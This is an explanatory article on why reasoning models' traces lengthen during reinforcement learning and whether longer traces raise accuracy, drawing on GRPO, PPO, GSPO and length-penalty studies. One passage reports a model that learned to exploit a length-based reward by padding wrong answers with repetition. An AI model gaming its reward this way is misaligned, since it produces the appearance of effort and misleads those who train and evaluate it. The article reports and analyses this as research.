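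Dividing by *Lᵢ* causes the length effect. At the start of an update, each token's probability gets a push proportional to *Aᵢ*/*Lᵢ*. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25. This matches the earlier example with 4 correct responses out of 16, so the advantages are again +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. The table gives the push per token, multiplied by 1,000 for readability. The last column uses Liu and colleagues' corrected formula, with a fixed divisor of 1,000 tokens.

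| Response | Length | Push per token, GRPO | Push per token, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| Wrong | 500 | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 5,000 | −0.12 | −0.25 |

GRPO penalises each token of a 5,000-token wrong response a tenth as much as each token of a 500-token one. Short wrong responses therefore become rare faster than long ones, and the model's wrong responses get longer. Among correct responses, GRPO favours short ones because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly.

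The standard derivation of the gradient of expected reward contains no division by length. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token should get the full advantage regardless of the response's length. Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm, and found that all five divided by response length even though the published formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and the division does no harm. Two of the five implementations came from projects that had replicated DeepSeek's length growth, so those replications don't rule out the bias.

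### What changed when the division was gone

The corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), replaces the response's length with a constant. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both algorithms on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks.

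Under both algorithms, response length at first rose with reward. When reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about the same. The pattern was similar in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model first trained on extra mathematical text. With GRPO, the model's response length and accuracy rose together, which could easily look like the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO largely prevented the growth in length.

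These are good reasons to think that some of the growth in trace length under GRPO brings no benefit in small models. But the experiment removed two terms at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Traces also grew early in training under Dr. GRPO, so the bias is not the only cause.

The bias also doesn't readily explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. On 500 mathematics questions, Liu and colleagues found that the average length rose about eightfold from the base model to R1-Zero, from 621 to 4,965 characters for correct responses and from 1,039 to 8,206 for incorrect ones. Dividing by length should favour shorter responses among the correct ones. The bias could still have lengthened them indirectly, since a model can't predict whether an attempt will succeed, and a habit learned from failures may carry over to every problem. But selection for longer successful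 attempts would explain the growth more simply.

### GSPO has a similar bias and shorter traces

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a later variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one per token. Its gradient still includes a division by response length. But when Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each algorithm under otherwise identical settings, the model's responses got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

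They attribute the reversal to clipping. When a response's ratio leaves the permitted range, GSPO drops the whole response from the update rather than a few of its tokens. In these experiments the range let the ratio rise by 0.0025 but fall by only 0.002. Training raises the ratio of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones, so the narrower limit removed more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominated the updates, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones among them.

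The team's algorithm, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by the response's length, which cancels the division by length. Traces then grew faster than under GSPO, and accuracy improved, by up to 2.9% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. So removing a division by length shortened traces in Dr. GRPO but lengthened them in LUSPO. The direction of the bias depends on whether correct or wrong responses dominate the updates.

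Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the bias fairly unimportant in GRPO itself, because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each step. This is hard to reconcile with Dr. GRPO's results, though the two teams used different models and data. The choice of training problems also affects length. Under GSPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses became much shorter when it trained only on 39,000 image-based questions, and longer when the team added 17,000 harder mathematics problems. The loss was the same in both runs, so the difference came from which responses earned reward.

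### PPO on problems the model cannot solve

Fatemi and colleagues argue that PPO lengthens wrong responses too, and that this explains most of the growth, rather than any need for more reasoning. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Each token's advantage is a weighted sum of the changes in that prediction from that token onwards, where a change *k* tokens later has weight *λᵏ*. With the common setting *λ* = 0.95, the final reward's weight is about 36% for a token 20 tokens before the end and less than 1% for a token 100 tokens before the end.

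Let *R* be the final surprise, the reward minus the value network's last prediction. Its weights over all the tokens add up to about 1/(1 − *λ*), or 20. Averaging over a response of *T* tokens gives the result

average loss ≈ −*R* / (*T*(1 − *λ*)) + an error of at most about *ε*/(1 − *λ*)

where *ε* is the largest change in the value network's prediction from one token to the next. If *R* is −0.5, the main term is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the answer is wrong. When *R* is positive the loss is negative, and shorter responses make it lower. With *λ* = 1 the main term doesn't depend on length at all.

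The result assumes that the reward arrives only at the last token, that responses are long, and that the software averages the loss over each response's own length, which Liu and colleagues had called a mistake. It also assumes that *R* has the same sign as the reward. If every response scored −0.5 and the value network learned to predict that exactly, *R* would be zero and the effect would vanish. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on changes to the value network keeps its predictions from becoming that accurate.

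Two further problems weaken the argument. First, the main term shrinks as responses get longer, but the bound on the error does not. For a response of 10,000 tokens with *R* = −0.5, the main term is sure to outweigh the error only if the prediction never changes by more than 0.00005 per token. Errors in opposite directions may cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Second, training follows the gradient, which changes the probabilities of tokens in responses the model has already written. It does not search for responses with a low loss, so a lower loss on a long response doesn't by itself make long responses more likely.

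A more direct explanation could be that, with *λ* = 0.95, nearly all of the penalty falls on the last few dozen tokens, where the model states its answer and stops. Making those tokens less likely would tend to keep the model writing.

Fatemi and colleagues also ran an experiment in which length could not improve the reward. They used PPO to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved, even after extensive sampling. Every response scored −0.5. As the responses grew longer, the loss fell, which the researchers take as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. The two could be correlated for other reasons, such as the value network getting better at predicting failure. Still, the responses grew longer even though there were no correct answers to reinforce, so something other than rewarding correct answers must have lengthened them.

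On the same four problems, GRPO instead shortened responses to fewer than 80 tokens. When all responses to a question get the same score, every advantage is zero, so dividing by length has no effect. Only a penalty for departing from the original model remained, and responses shrank probably because shorter ones incur less of it. Such questions are common. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets, and only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers. In GRPO, then, the pressure on length comes from problems the model sometimes solves.

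### The dispute over the denominator

Fatemi and colleagues' objection to Liu and colleagues' reasoning about GRPO is correct for the value of the loss, but Liu and colleagues' argument concerns the gradient. The objection is that a longer response increases the divisor but also adds terms to the sum being divided, so the loss need not shrink. At the start of an update, every ratio is 1, and a response contributes the same amount to the loss whatever its length. But compared with the gradient of expected reward, GRPO gives a 5,000-token response a weight ten times too small relative to a 500-token one, and the extra terms don't correct that. Fatemi and colleagues use the same factor in a later theorem to explain why GRPO reinforces shorter correct responses more strongly.

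Their alternative explanation is that when the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of the token that ends the response reduces the loss, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. The proof holds all earlier tokens fixed, but a real GRPO update also lowers the probability of the earlier tokens in the wrong response, including every "wait" the model wrote instead of stopping. The theorem doesn't establish which effect is larger.

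An experiment by Mu and colleagues suggests that training on wrong answers may favour longer outputs even without the division by length. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on its wrong responses and another only on its correct ones, then limited both to 8,192 tokens on AIME 2024. Under the limit, the first copy's score fell by 5.26 points and the second's by 3.75, so the first apparently depended more on long outputs. When they removed the division by length, the drops were 4.90 and 3.70. The gap narrowed only a little, but it was small to begin with, and the benchmark has just 30 problems.

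### The stopping-time theorem

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, make a more general claim. They say that any reward that ignores length makes overthinking optimal, regardless of the algorithm, base model or training data. Their argument uses a simplified model of reasoning. A problem requires *K* successful advances. At each step the model chooses one of three actions:

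- ADVANCE, which succeeds with probability *p*, independently of earlier steps
- IDLE, which does nothing
- STOP, which ends the trace

The reward is 1 if the model has made at least *K* successful advances by the time it stops, and 0 otherwise. The theorem is that no strategy with a finite expected stopping time is optimal.

Zhai and colleagues start with any strategy that has a finite expected stopping time and construct a better one. The new strategy copies the old one but, if the old one would stop with too few successes, keeps advancing until it has *K*, so it succeeds with probability 1. They treat the number of successes in the old strategy's finite number of attempts, *M*, as binomial, like the number of heads in *M* coin tosses. All the attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*, which is greater than zero, so the old strategy sometimes fails and can't be optimal.

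The binomial step is wrong if the model can track its own progress, because the model can then advance until it has *K* successes and stop. If *K* is 3 and *p* is one half, this strategy takes six attempts on average and always earns the reward. The number of attempts depends on their outcomes, so the number of successes is always three and does not follow a binomial distribution. This strategy is optimal and has a finite expected stopping time, which contradicts the theorem.

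Zhai and colleagues let the model choose each action based on the trace so far. Their proof requires this, because the improved strategy has to check whether it has reached *K*. If the original strategy is to stop immediately, the improved one is the counterexample above.

The binomial step holds for a model that can't tell whether its attempts have worked. Each further attempt then slightly raises the chance of success, so no stopping point is best. But the model would have to keep trying forever to be certain of success, so it would never give an answer. Real models fall between these cases because they can often, but not always, check a result. They gain more from continuing when they are less sure.

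Three other assumptions matter:

- **No token limit.** With a limit, some strategy is optimal and its expected length is finite. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that context windows keep real traces finite. A model that reaches the limit without answering earns nothing, so it also has a reason to stop in time. A limit doesn't make a model concise, however. When Mu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, its average length on four benchmarks fell only from 6,057 tokens to 5,719.
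- **No harm from extra steps.** In the simplified model, a success is permanent. If each idle step instead had a 0.1% chance of overturning a correct answer for good, then after 1,000 such steps only 37% of correct answers would survive, and the reward would favour stopping early. Zhai and colleagues' own data are at least consistent with harm, since DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was only 44.4% in the longest tenth of its traces, though those traces probably also came from harder problems.
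- **Optimal strategies are what training finds.** The theorem doesn't describe how GRPO or PPO changes a model, so even a correct version would not show that a given run moves towards longer traces.

In the simplified model, a strategy that solves the problem, idles for 1,000 steps and then stops earns the same reward as one that stops as soon as it has solved it. A reward that ignores length therefore neither removes harmless padding nor adds it, so something else has to make the traces grow.

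### When length stays flat, runs away or collapses

Reinforcement learning often shortens traces at first. Fatemi and colleagues point to earlier projects in which this happened during training on mathematics, without hurting accuracy. In their own experiments with problems from AIME 2024 that the model solved between 16% and 37.5% of the time, responses shortened as accuracy rose, under both PPO and GRPO. They then trained the model with PPO on only eight mathematics problems, with no reward for brevity. Its average response length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Accuracy fell by one to three points on the three mathematics benchmarks and rose on the science benchmark.

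In other runs, length grows until training fails. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long traces from another model, then trained them with PPO and a plain correctness reward. Responses grew until they hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens. More and more were cut off, and accuracy dropped to near zero. The team used OpenRLHF, one of the libraries that Liu and colleagues found to divide by response length, so the bias may have contributed.

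Yang and colleagues stabilised training with a reward that depends on length. It is higher for short correct responses than for long ones, and it penalises short wrong responses more than long ones. This is roughly the preference that GRPO's division creates by accident. With enough training, the model learned to exploit the reward by repeating itself to lengthen its wrong answers on hard questions. It also used the word "alternatively", a sign of trying another approach, less often. A penalty for repetition reduced the problem.

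The reward's definition can also remove the trace almost entirely. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared an ordinary correctness reward with one based on the log-probability that the model gives a reference answer after its trace. The second kind also works for questions with no checkable answer, such as proofs. They trained two models of 3 billion parameters, with these average trace lengths in tokens:

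| Model and task | Before training | Correctness reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 321 | 299 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 452 | 381 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 355 | 295 | 437 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 218 | 454 | 533 |
| Llama, proofs | 474 | – | 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | – | 5 |
| Llama, general instructions | 134 | – | 14 |
| Qwen, general instructions | 84 | – | 17 |

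These counts include about five formatting tokens, so almost no reasoning remained on proofs. The models then predicted the reference answers about as well as models trained to answer without any reasoning trace. On mathematics, traces under the log-probability reward shortened early in training and later recovered.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely reason for the early drop in trace length. Before training, longer traces tended to have a lower log-probability for the correct answer, so the reward favoured short ones from the start. The same selection lengthens traces when long attempts succeed more often. This correlation doesn't explain why trace length recovered on mathematics but not on proofs, and the researchers have no complete explanation for that.

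Llama is another exception in the correctness column. Its traces did not grow on either mathematics dataset, although its accuracy on MATH rose from 17.1% to 42.7%. Accuracy can therefore rise without longer traces, but much of the apparent gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, since Liu and colleagues had measured the same model at 38.8% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Qwen's traces doubled under the same algorithm, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe as an unbiased version of GRPO.

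### Growth without benefit

Some growth clearly brings no benefit. PPO lengthened responses to four problems that the model never solved, and Yang and colleagues' model padded its wrong answers with repetition because it was rewarded for length. GRPO's continued growth after the reward levelled off probably brought no benefit either, since Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers. The likely cause in these cases is the loss or the shape of the reward, and a correctness reward that ignores length does nothing to reverse the growth.

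The tokens that a biased loss adds may still be useful. Suppose GRPO's division by length leads a model to write another 2,000 tokens on problems it tends to get wrong. Some of those tokens may hold a second attempt that succeeds, and the reward will then reinforce it. Fatemi and colleagues describe this same sequence, in which the extra text occasionally leads to a correct answer. LUSPO's longer traces came with higher accuracy, even though the team changed only the loss.

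Even if long responses earn more reward, their extra tokens aren't necessarily useful computation. Training can favor long responses because they contain one useful step, and reinforce thousands of idle tokens along with it.

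## Whether longer traces give more correct answers

Reasoning models usually write more when they get a question wrong than when they get it right. Much of that difference reflects how hard the questions are. When researchers train a model to write at several lengths and test it on the same questions, accuracy usually rises with length up to a point and then levels off or falls. That point varies with the model and the task, and on the hardest problems some models don't reach it.

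### Why wrong answers have longer traces

Fatemi and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's wrong answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, were more than three times as long as its correct ones. Wrong answers are also longer in models that write short solutions. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 tokens when it was right and 1,107 when it was wrong.

A gap like this can appear even if length has no effect on accuracy. Suppose a test contains 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. A model writes 1,000 tokens on every easy problem and solves 90% of them, and writes 10,000 tokens on every hard problem and solves 30%. Then

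- correct traces average (90 × 1,000 + 30 × 10,000) / 120 = 3,250 tokens
- wrong traces average (10 × 1,000 + 70 × 10,000) / 80 = 8,875 tokens.

The averages would be the same even if every hard problem the model solved had required at least 10,000 tokens. So the raw pattern doesn't show that long traces do harm, or even that they don't help.

AIME problems are all fairly hard, so difficulty should matter less there. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on AIME were 1.9 times as long as its correct ones, compared with 3.3 times on MATH500.

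### Many attempts at the same question

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared only attempts at the same question, to remove the effect of differences between questions. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B, on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 difficult science questions. They subtracted the model's average length for that question from each trace's length, did the same for correctness, and correlated the remainders. In most models, shorter traces were still more likely to be correct, most consistently on the harder mathematics problems. Results on easier problems were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces.

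This comparison controls for the question but not for what happens during an attempt. A model that makes an early mistake may write more because it is stuck. In that case, stopping it sooner would not produce the right answer.

Feng and colleagues therefore looked for a more specific measure than length. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of steps, then measured the share of failed steps, meaning those that belonged to abandoned attempts. A lower share went with higher accuracy in all ten models on both sets of questions, which was not true of length. The team also drew 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem and kept the one with the lowest share of failed steps. This raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice, while keeping the shortest attempt usually helped less. Choosing among finished traces changes none of them, so this test shows only that the share is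 a good predictor, although the team counts it as causal evidence.

Their editing experiment comes closer to a causal test. They took 80 traces from R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B that ended in wrong answers, and cut each off after an abandoned attempt. The model then continued from that point eight times, with the failed attempt left in, removed, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often it reached the correct answer.

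| Model and failed attempt | Left in | Removed | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that an abandoned attempt still influences what the model writes next. If so, these passages make the answer worse, so they aren't padding. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because all the traces had ended in failure. Restarting a failed trace from an earlier point gives the model another chance to get the answer right, so accuracy might have improved somewhat even if the deleted text was harmless. Making the same cuts in traces that ended correctly would help separate the two effects.

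### Traces that never finish

Some very long traces are long because the model repeats itself. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran nine open-weight reasoning models on three sets of programming problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. The limit cut off 3,298 responses, and 2,848 of these (86.4%) counted as loops because the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. They checked the rest by hand and found some looser repetition that this rule had missed. About nine in ten of the cut-off responses came from LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three sets.

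The 86% figure applies only to responses that hit the limit, and it depends on what the limit is. A higher limit would let some slow but productive traces finish, so loops would probably make up more of the responses that still hit it.

Loops can account for part of the link between length and error even on a single question. A response that loops until it reaches the token limit has the maximum length and counts as wrong because it never states an answer. If 90 wrong responses have 4,000 tokens each and another 10 loop to 16,000, the loops raise the average length of a wrong response from 4,000 to 5,200 tokens.

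Huang and colleagues also sampled 10,000 responses to one programming problem from each of three DeepSeek models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the median failed response had 9,489 tokens and the median successful one 8,296, a fairly small gap. On an easier problem, the mean was 2,037 tokens for failed responses and 850 for successful ones, but a few responses stuck in loops can shift a mean a lot.

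### Training the same model to different lengths

Comparing a model's own traces can't show how accurate it would be if it had learned to write longer or shorter ones. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tested this directly in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train many copies of each of three models: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. All copies of a model trained on the same mathematics problems, with the same 16,000-token limit and for the same number of steps, but differed in how strongly the training favoured short responses.

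Some copies had no length penalty. They trained with GRPO or with DAPO, a variant that divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group rather than by each response's own length. The others used one of three methods of length control, at several strengths:

- **RLOO-LP**, from Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), gives a correct response a reward of 1 − *α* × σ(*z*). Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average correct response to the same question, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With *α* = 0.2, a correct response of average length earns 0.90 and one that is two standard deviations longer earns 0.82. A wrong response earns 0, so a long correct answer always beats a short wrong one.
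- **ALP** subtracts *β* × length × the share of attempts at the question that succeed. With *β* = 0.0001, a 10,000-token response loses a full point on a question the model always solves, but only 0.06 on one it solves once in 16 attempts.
- **DRPO** leaves the reward alone and gives shorter correct responses more weight in the update.

Nohara and colleagues tested every method on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but only DAPO and ALP on the other two models. On all four mathematics benchmarks, the most accurate copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B produced traces of intermediate length, and accuracy was lower at the longest lengths. Under all three kinds of length control, accuracy peaked and then levelled off or fell as traces got longer. The same happened in separate training runs on programming problems.

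The drop was clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The best ALP copy scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the copy with no penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Accuracy peaked less sharply among the ALP copies of Qwen3-1.7B, and the copy with no penalty matched or slightly beat that peak.

On AIME 2025, accuracy was still rising at the longest lengths for both Qwen3 models. It went from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. So the longest traces from Qwen3-4B-Base did worse than medium ones on the 2024 exam but better on the 2025 exam. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the later exam is harder and that accuracy on it peaks beyond the lengths they trained. That is plausible, but each exam has only 30 problems, so the 5.2-point drop on AIME 2024 is about one and a half problems.

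The researchers checked two other explanations on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Copies that write short responses process fewer tokens in the same number of training steps, so they may have learned less. But the copies with strong penalties still did worse when every copy had the same computing time. Long responses might also have reached the test's 32,000-token limit, but accuracy still fell at the longest lengths when the researchers doubled it.

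### Better most common answers, more scattered responses

Nohara and colleagues then sampled 16 or 64 responses to each mathematics problem and grouped them by final answer. They calculated how often the most common answer was correct, and measured scatter as the share of responses that gave any other answer. In most settings, the most common answer was correct more often as length increased, even after the accuracy of single responses had levelled off or begun to fall. Scatter increased at the longest lengths.

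An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: responses that are correct | 90% | 65% |
| Problem 2: responses that are correct | 30% | 45% |
| Problem 2: most frequent wrong answer | 60% | 20% |
| Accuracy of a single response | 60% | 55% |
| Problems whose most common answer is correct | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

With short traces, the model usually gives the same wrong answer to problem 2. With long traces, it usually avoids that answer, and the correct answer becomes the most common one, but it also gets problem 1 wrong more often. Overall, a single response is less likely to be correct with long traces.

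For models that write longer traces, the most common answer is correct on more problems, but these models also give other answers more often. If the extra tokens were padding, the distribution of answers would be much the same at both lengths. A fall in accuracy beyond the peak is therefore not evidence of padding. The extra reasoning may be real computation, some of which leads the model away from a correct answer.

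So whether the longer traces are worth having depends on how people use the model. For a single response, the intermediate length is best. Someone who takes a majority vote over many responses could benefit from the longer ones, but would have to generate a lot of text, since 64 responses of 12,000 tokens come to 768,000 tokens per question.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, each length comes from a separately trained copy of the model, and a strong length penalty may have interfered with learning. If so, the long-writing copies' most common answers would be better because those copies learned more, not because they write more. Second, some of the extra scatter could come from loops that never reach an answer rather than from reasoning that reaches a different one. Most responses that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000, which Nohara and colleagues take as a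 sign that cut-off responses are not the main cause of the decline. This does show that the particular limit isn't the cause, but many responses of that length are probably loops, which would fail under either limit.

### One model with a token budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, avoided comparing models with different weights by training one model to write to a requested length. Each prompt ended with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the target. A response that missed the target by 500 tokens had 0.15 deducted from its reward.

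The 1.5-billion-parameter model ran with budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so each doubling of length added about the same number of points. The relationship was weaker on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that requires less reasoning.

This fits the peaks that Nohara and colleagues found, since even the largest budget is well below the 6,600 tokens at which Qwen3-4B-Base did best on AIME 2024. The budgeted model scored about one percentage point lower than the same model trained without budgets, mostly because of AIME, where the other model could write much longer traces. A version that treated the budget as a maximum scored as well as the model trained without budgets, often with half as many tokens as the exact-length version.

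### Easy problems, hard problems and stronger models

Turning reasoning off hardly changes a strong model's accuracy on easy problems but lowers it on hard ones. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model that Huang and colleagues tested, solved 96.3% of the short programming exercises in HumanEval without a reasoning trace, using 297 tokens per response, and 95.7% with one, using 6,257. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the trace raised its accuracy from 77.8% to 83.7% and its tokens per response from 1,994 to 10,070. The benefit might have been larger with a higher token limit, since 19% of the responses with reasoning were cut off. Reasoning helped the much smaller Qwen3-8B far more on LiveCodeBench, raising its accuracy from 40.6% to 61.6%.

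Training with a length penalty also removes more text from easy problems than from hard ones. Arora and Zanette compared reinforcement learning with a length penalty of *α* = 0.2 against the same training with no penalty. The penalty reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but by only 22% on AIME 2024. Training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a penalty shortened its AIME responses from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered its accuracy by 2%.

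*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a strict limit instead of a gradual penalty. A response earned a reward only if it stated the correct answer within the limit, which fell from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. At test time the models could write up to 32,768 tokens.

| Model | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.9% → 83.2% | 5,560 → 1,938 | 29.4% → 27.1% | 15,484 → 5,631 |
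| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 88.5% → 86.9% | 3,084 → 1,881 | 40.3% → 36.5% | 9,463 → 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.1% → 93.8% | 4,289 → 2,162 | 78.8% → 72.5% | 13,822 → 7,631 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B appeared to lose almost no accuracy, but this was its first reinforcement learning, and the gains from that training probably offset some of the loss from writing less. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which is the same model after extensive reinforcement learning, and QwQ-32B, which had also had such training, both lost accuracy, especially on AIME.

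These losses partly reflect how Hou and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep. Among the versions whose accuracy on earlier AIME exams was within 10% of the original's, they kept the one with the shortest responses. Versions with less shortening did better. QwQ-32B's responses on AIME 2024 could shrink from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with accuracy close to the original's, but accuracy dropped sharply below a certain length.

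So a model can learn to drop nearly half of its tokens on hard problems with little loss of accuracy. That doesn't prove the dropped tokens were padding in the original model. Training changes the weights, so the retrained model may express the same reasoning in fewer words, or compute in a single forward pass what it used to write out.

When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned to write less, much of the text it dropped seems to have been hesitation. On MATH500, phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" became much rarer per thousand tokens. Phrases that introduce checks became slightly rarer, and phrases associated with calculation became slightly more common.

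Shorter traces may also make a model less prone to loops. Fatemi and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH500. It scored 84.3% when it chose tokens with some randomness, but 70% when it always picked the most likely next token, which encourages repetition. After brief extra training that more than halved the length of its responses, it scored 81% either way.

### Does length follow difficulty?

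If extra tokens are useful computation, a model should write more when a problem needs more computation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compared trace lengths with the time people took to answer the same questions. Each of 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 questions. For each question, they read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between.

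After controlling for question length, Arthur found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 between response time and trace length in seven reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest correlation, with trace length accounting for about 30% of the remaining variation in response times. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.33 was not significantly higher, so reinforcement learning may have contributed little to the relationship.

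Arthur's experiment follows a 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues that found similar correlations on seven other kinds of task. Arthur notes that critics of that study questioned whether token count measures effort at all. A model could write more on questions that people find hard without the extra text contributing to its answers.

The link also depends on what makes a problem difficult. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) gave models ten kinds of puzzle in which they could separately vary the number of steps that have to happen in order and the number of states to distinguish. In a puzzle about a ball hidden under shuffled cups, for example, the number of shuffles determines the number of steps, and the number of cups determines the number of states. For each model and setting, they found the response length at which accuracy was highest.

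Across 11 models, this best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of states. The correlation with states ranged from −0.88 in one small DeepSeek model to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-32B. The theory of serial computation would predict the strong correlation with steps. But the lengths came from natural variation between responses, so failing attempts that ran on may explain part of the decline in accuracy beyond the peak.

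Models also write long traces for problems they can solve without them. On HumanEval, Qwen3.5-397B did just as well without traces as with them, solving nearly every problem either way, yet its traces averaged 6,052 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, where traces helped, they averaged 9,691 tokens and would have been longer without the token limit.

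## What happens when a trace is cut short

When researchers stop a reasoning model partway through its trace and make it answer, it often gives the answer it would have reached at the end. Between a quarter and nine-tenths of the trace comes after the model can first give that answer, depending on the model, the problems and the method. Much of this later text looks like padding, although the model may be able to answer early for reasons that have little to do with the trace, and checking can raise overall accuracy even if it leaves the answer unchanged in most traces.

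### The forced-answer test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the test under the name "early answering". They wanted to know whether a model's reasoning was post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it when its answer was already certain. The test works like this:

1. The model writes a full trace and answers the question.
2. The researchers split the trace into steps, such as sentences or paragraphs.
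3. They keep only the first step, add text that ends the reasoning and asks for the answer, and record the reply. This is the forced answer.
4. They repeat this with the first two steps, the first three, and so on.
5. They compare each forced answer with the correct answer, or with the one the model gave after its full trace.

Lanham and colleagues ran a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tests. This was before models learned to reason at length, and the traces averaged four sentences. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three school science tests, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

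Traces that changed more answers did not reliably improve accuracy. Cutting the trace affected answers more on a logical reasoning test than on any other test except algebra, but the full trace raised accuracy on the logic test by only one percentage point. On a sentence-completion test, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points.

### The redundancy ratio

Zhai and colleagues, the team behind the stopping-time theorem, turned the test into a single number for each correct trace:

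redundancy ratio = 1 − *k*\*/*N*

*N* is the number of steps in the trace, and *k*\* is the first step after which the forced answer is correct. Suppose a trace has 20 steps and the forced answer is first correct after step 4. Then *k*\* is 4 and the ratio is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, so the last 16 steps count as redundant. They would count as redundant even if the forced answers after steps 6, 7 and 8 were wrong, because *k*\* depends only on the first correct answer.

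Zhai and colleagues sampled three traces per problem from four models, on 60 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH500. They measured redundancy on the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that ended in a correct answer. They split the traces at paragraph breaks and before words such as "so" and "wait", and merged very short pieces. As a second measurement, they gave the same partial traces to an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, and recorded when it first found the correct answer.

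| Model | GSM8K, own answer | GSM8K, outside judge | MATH500, own answer | MATH500, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 60% | 91% | 60% |
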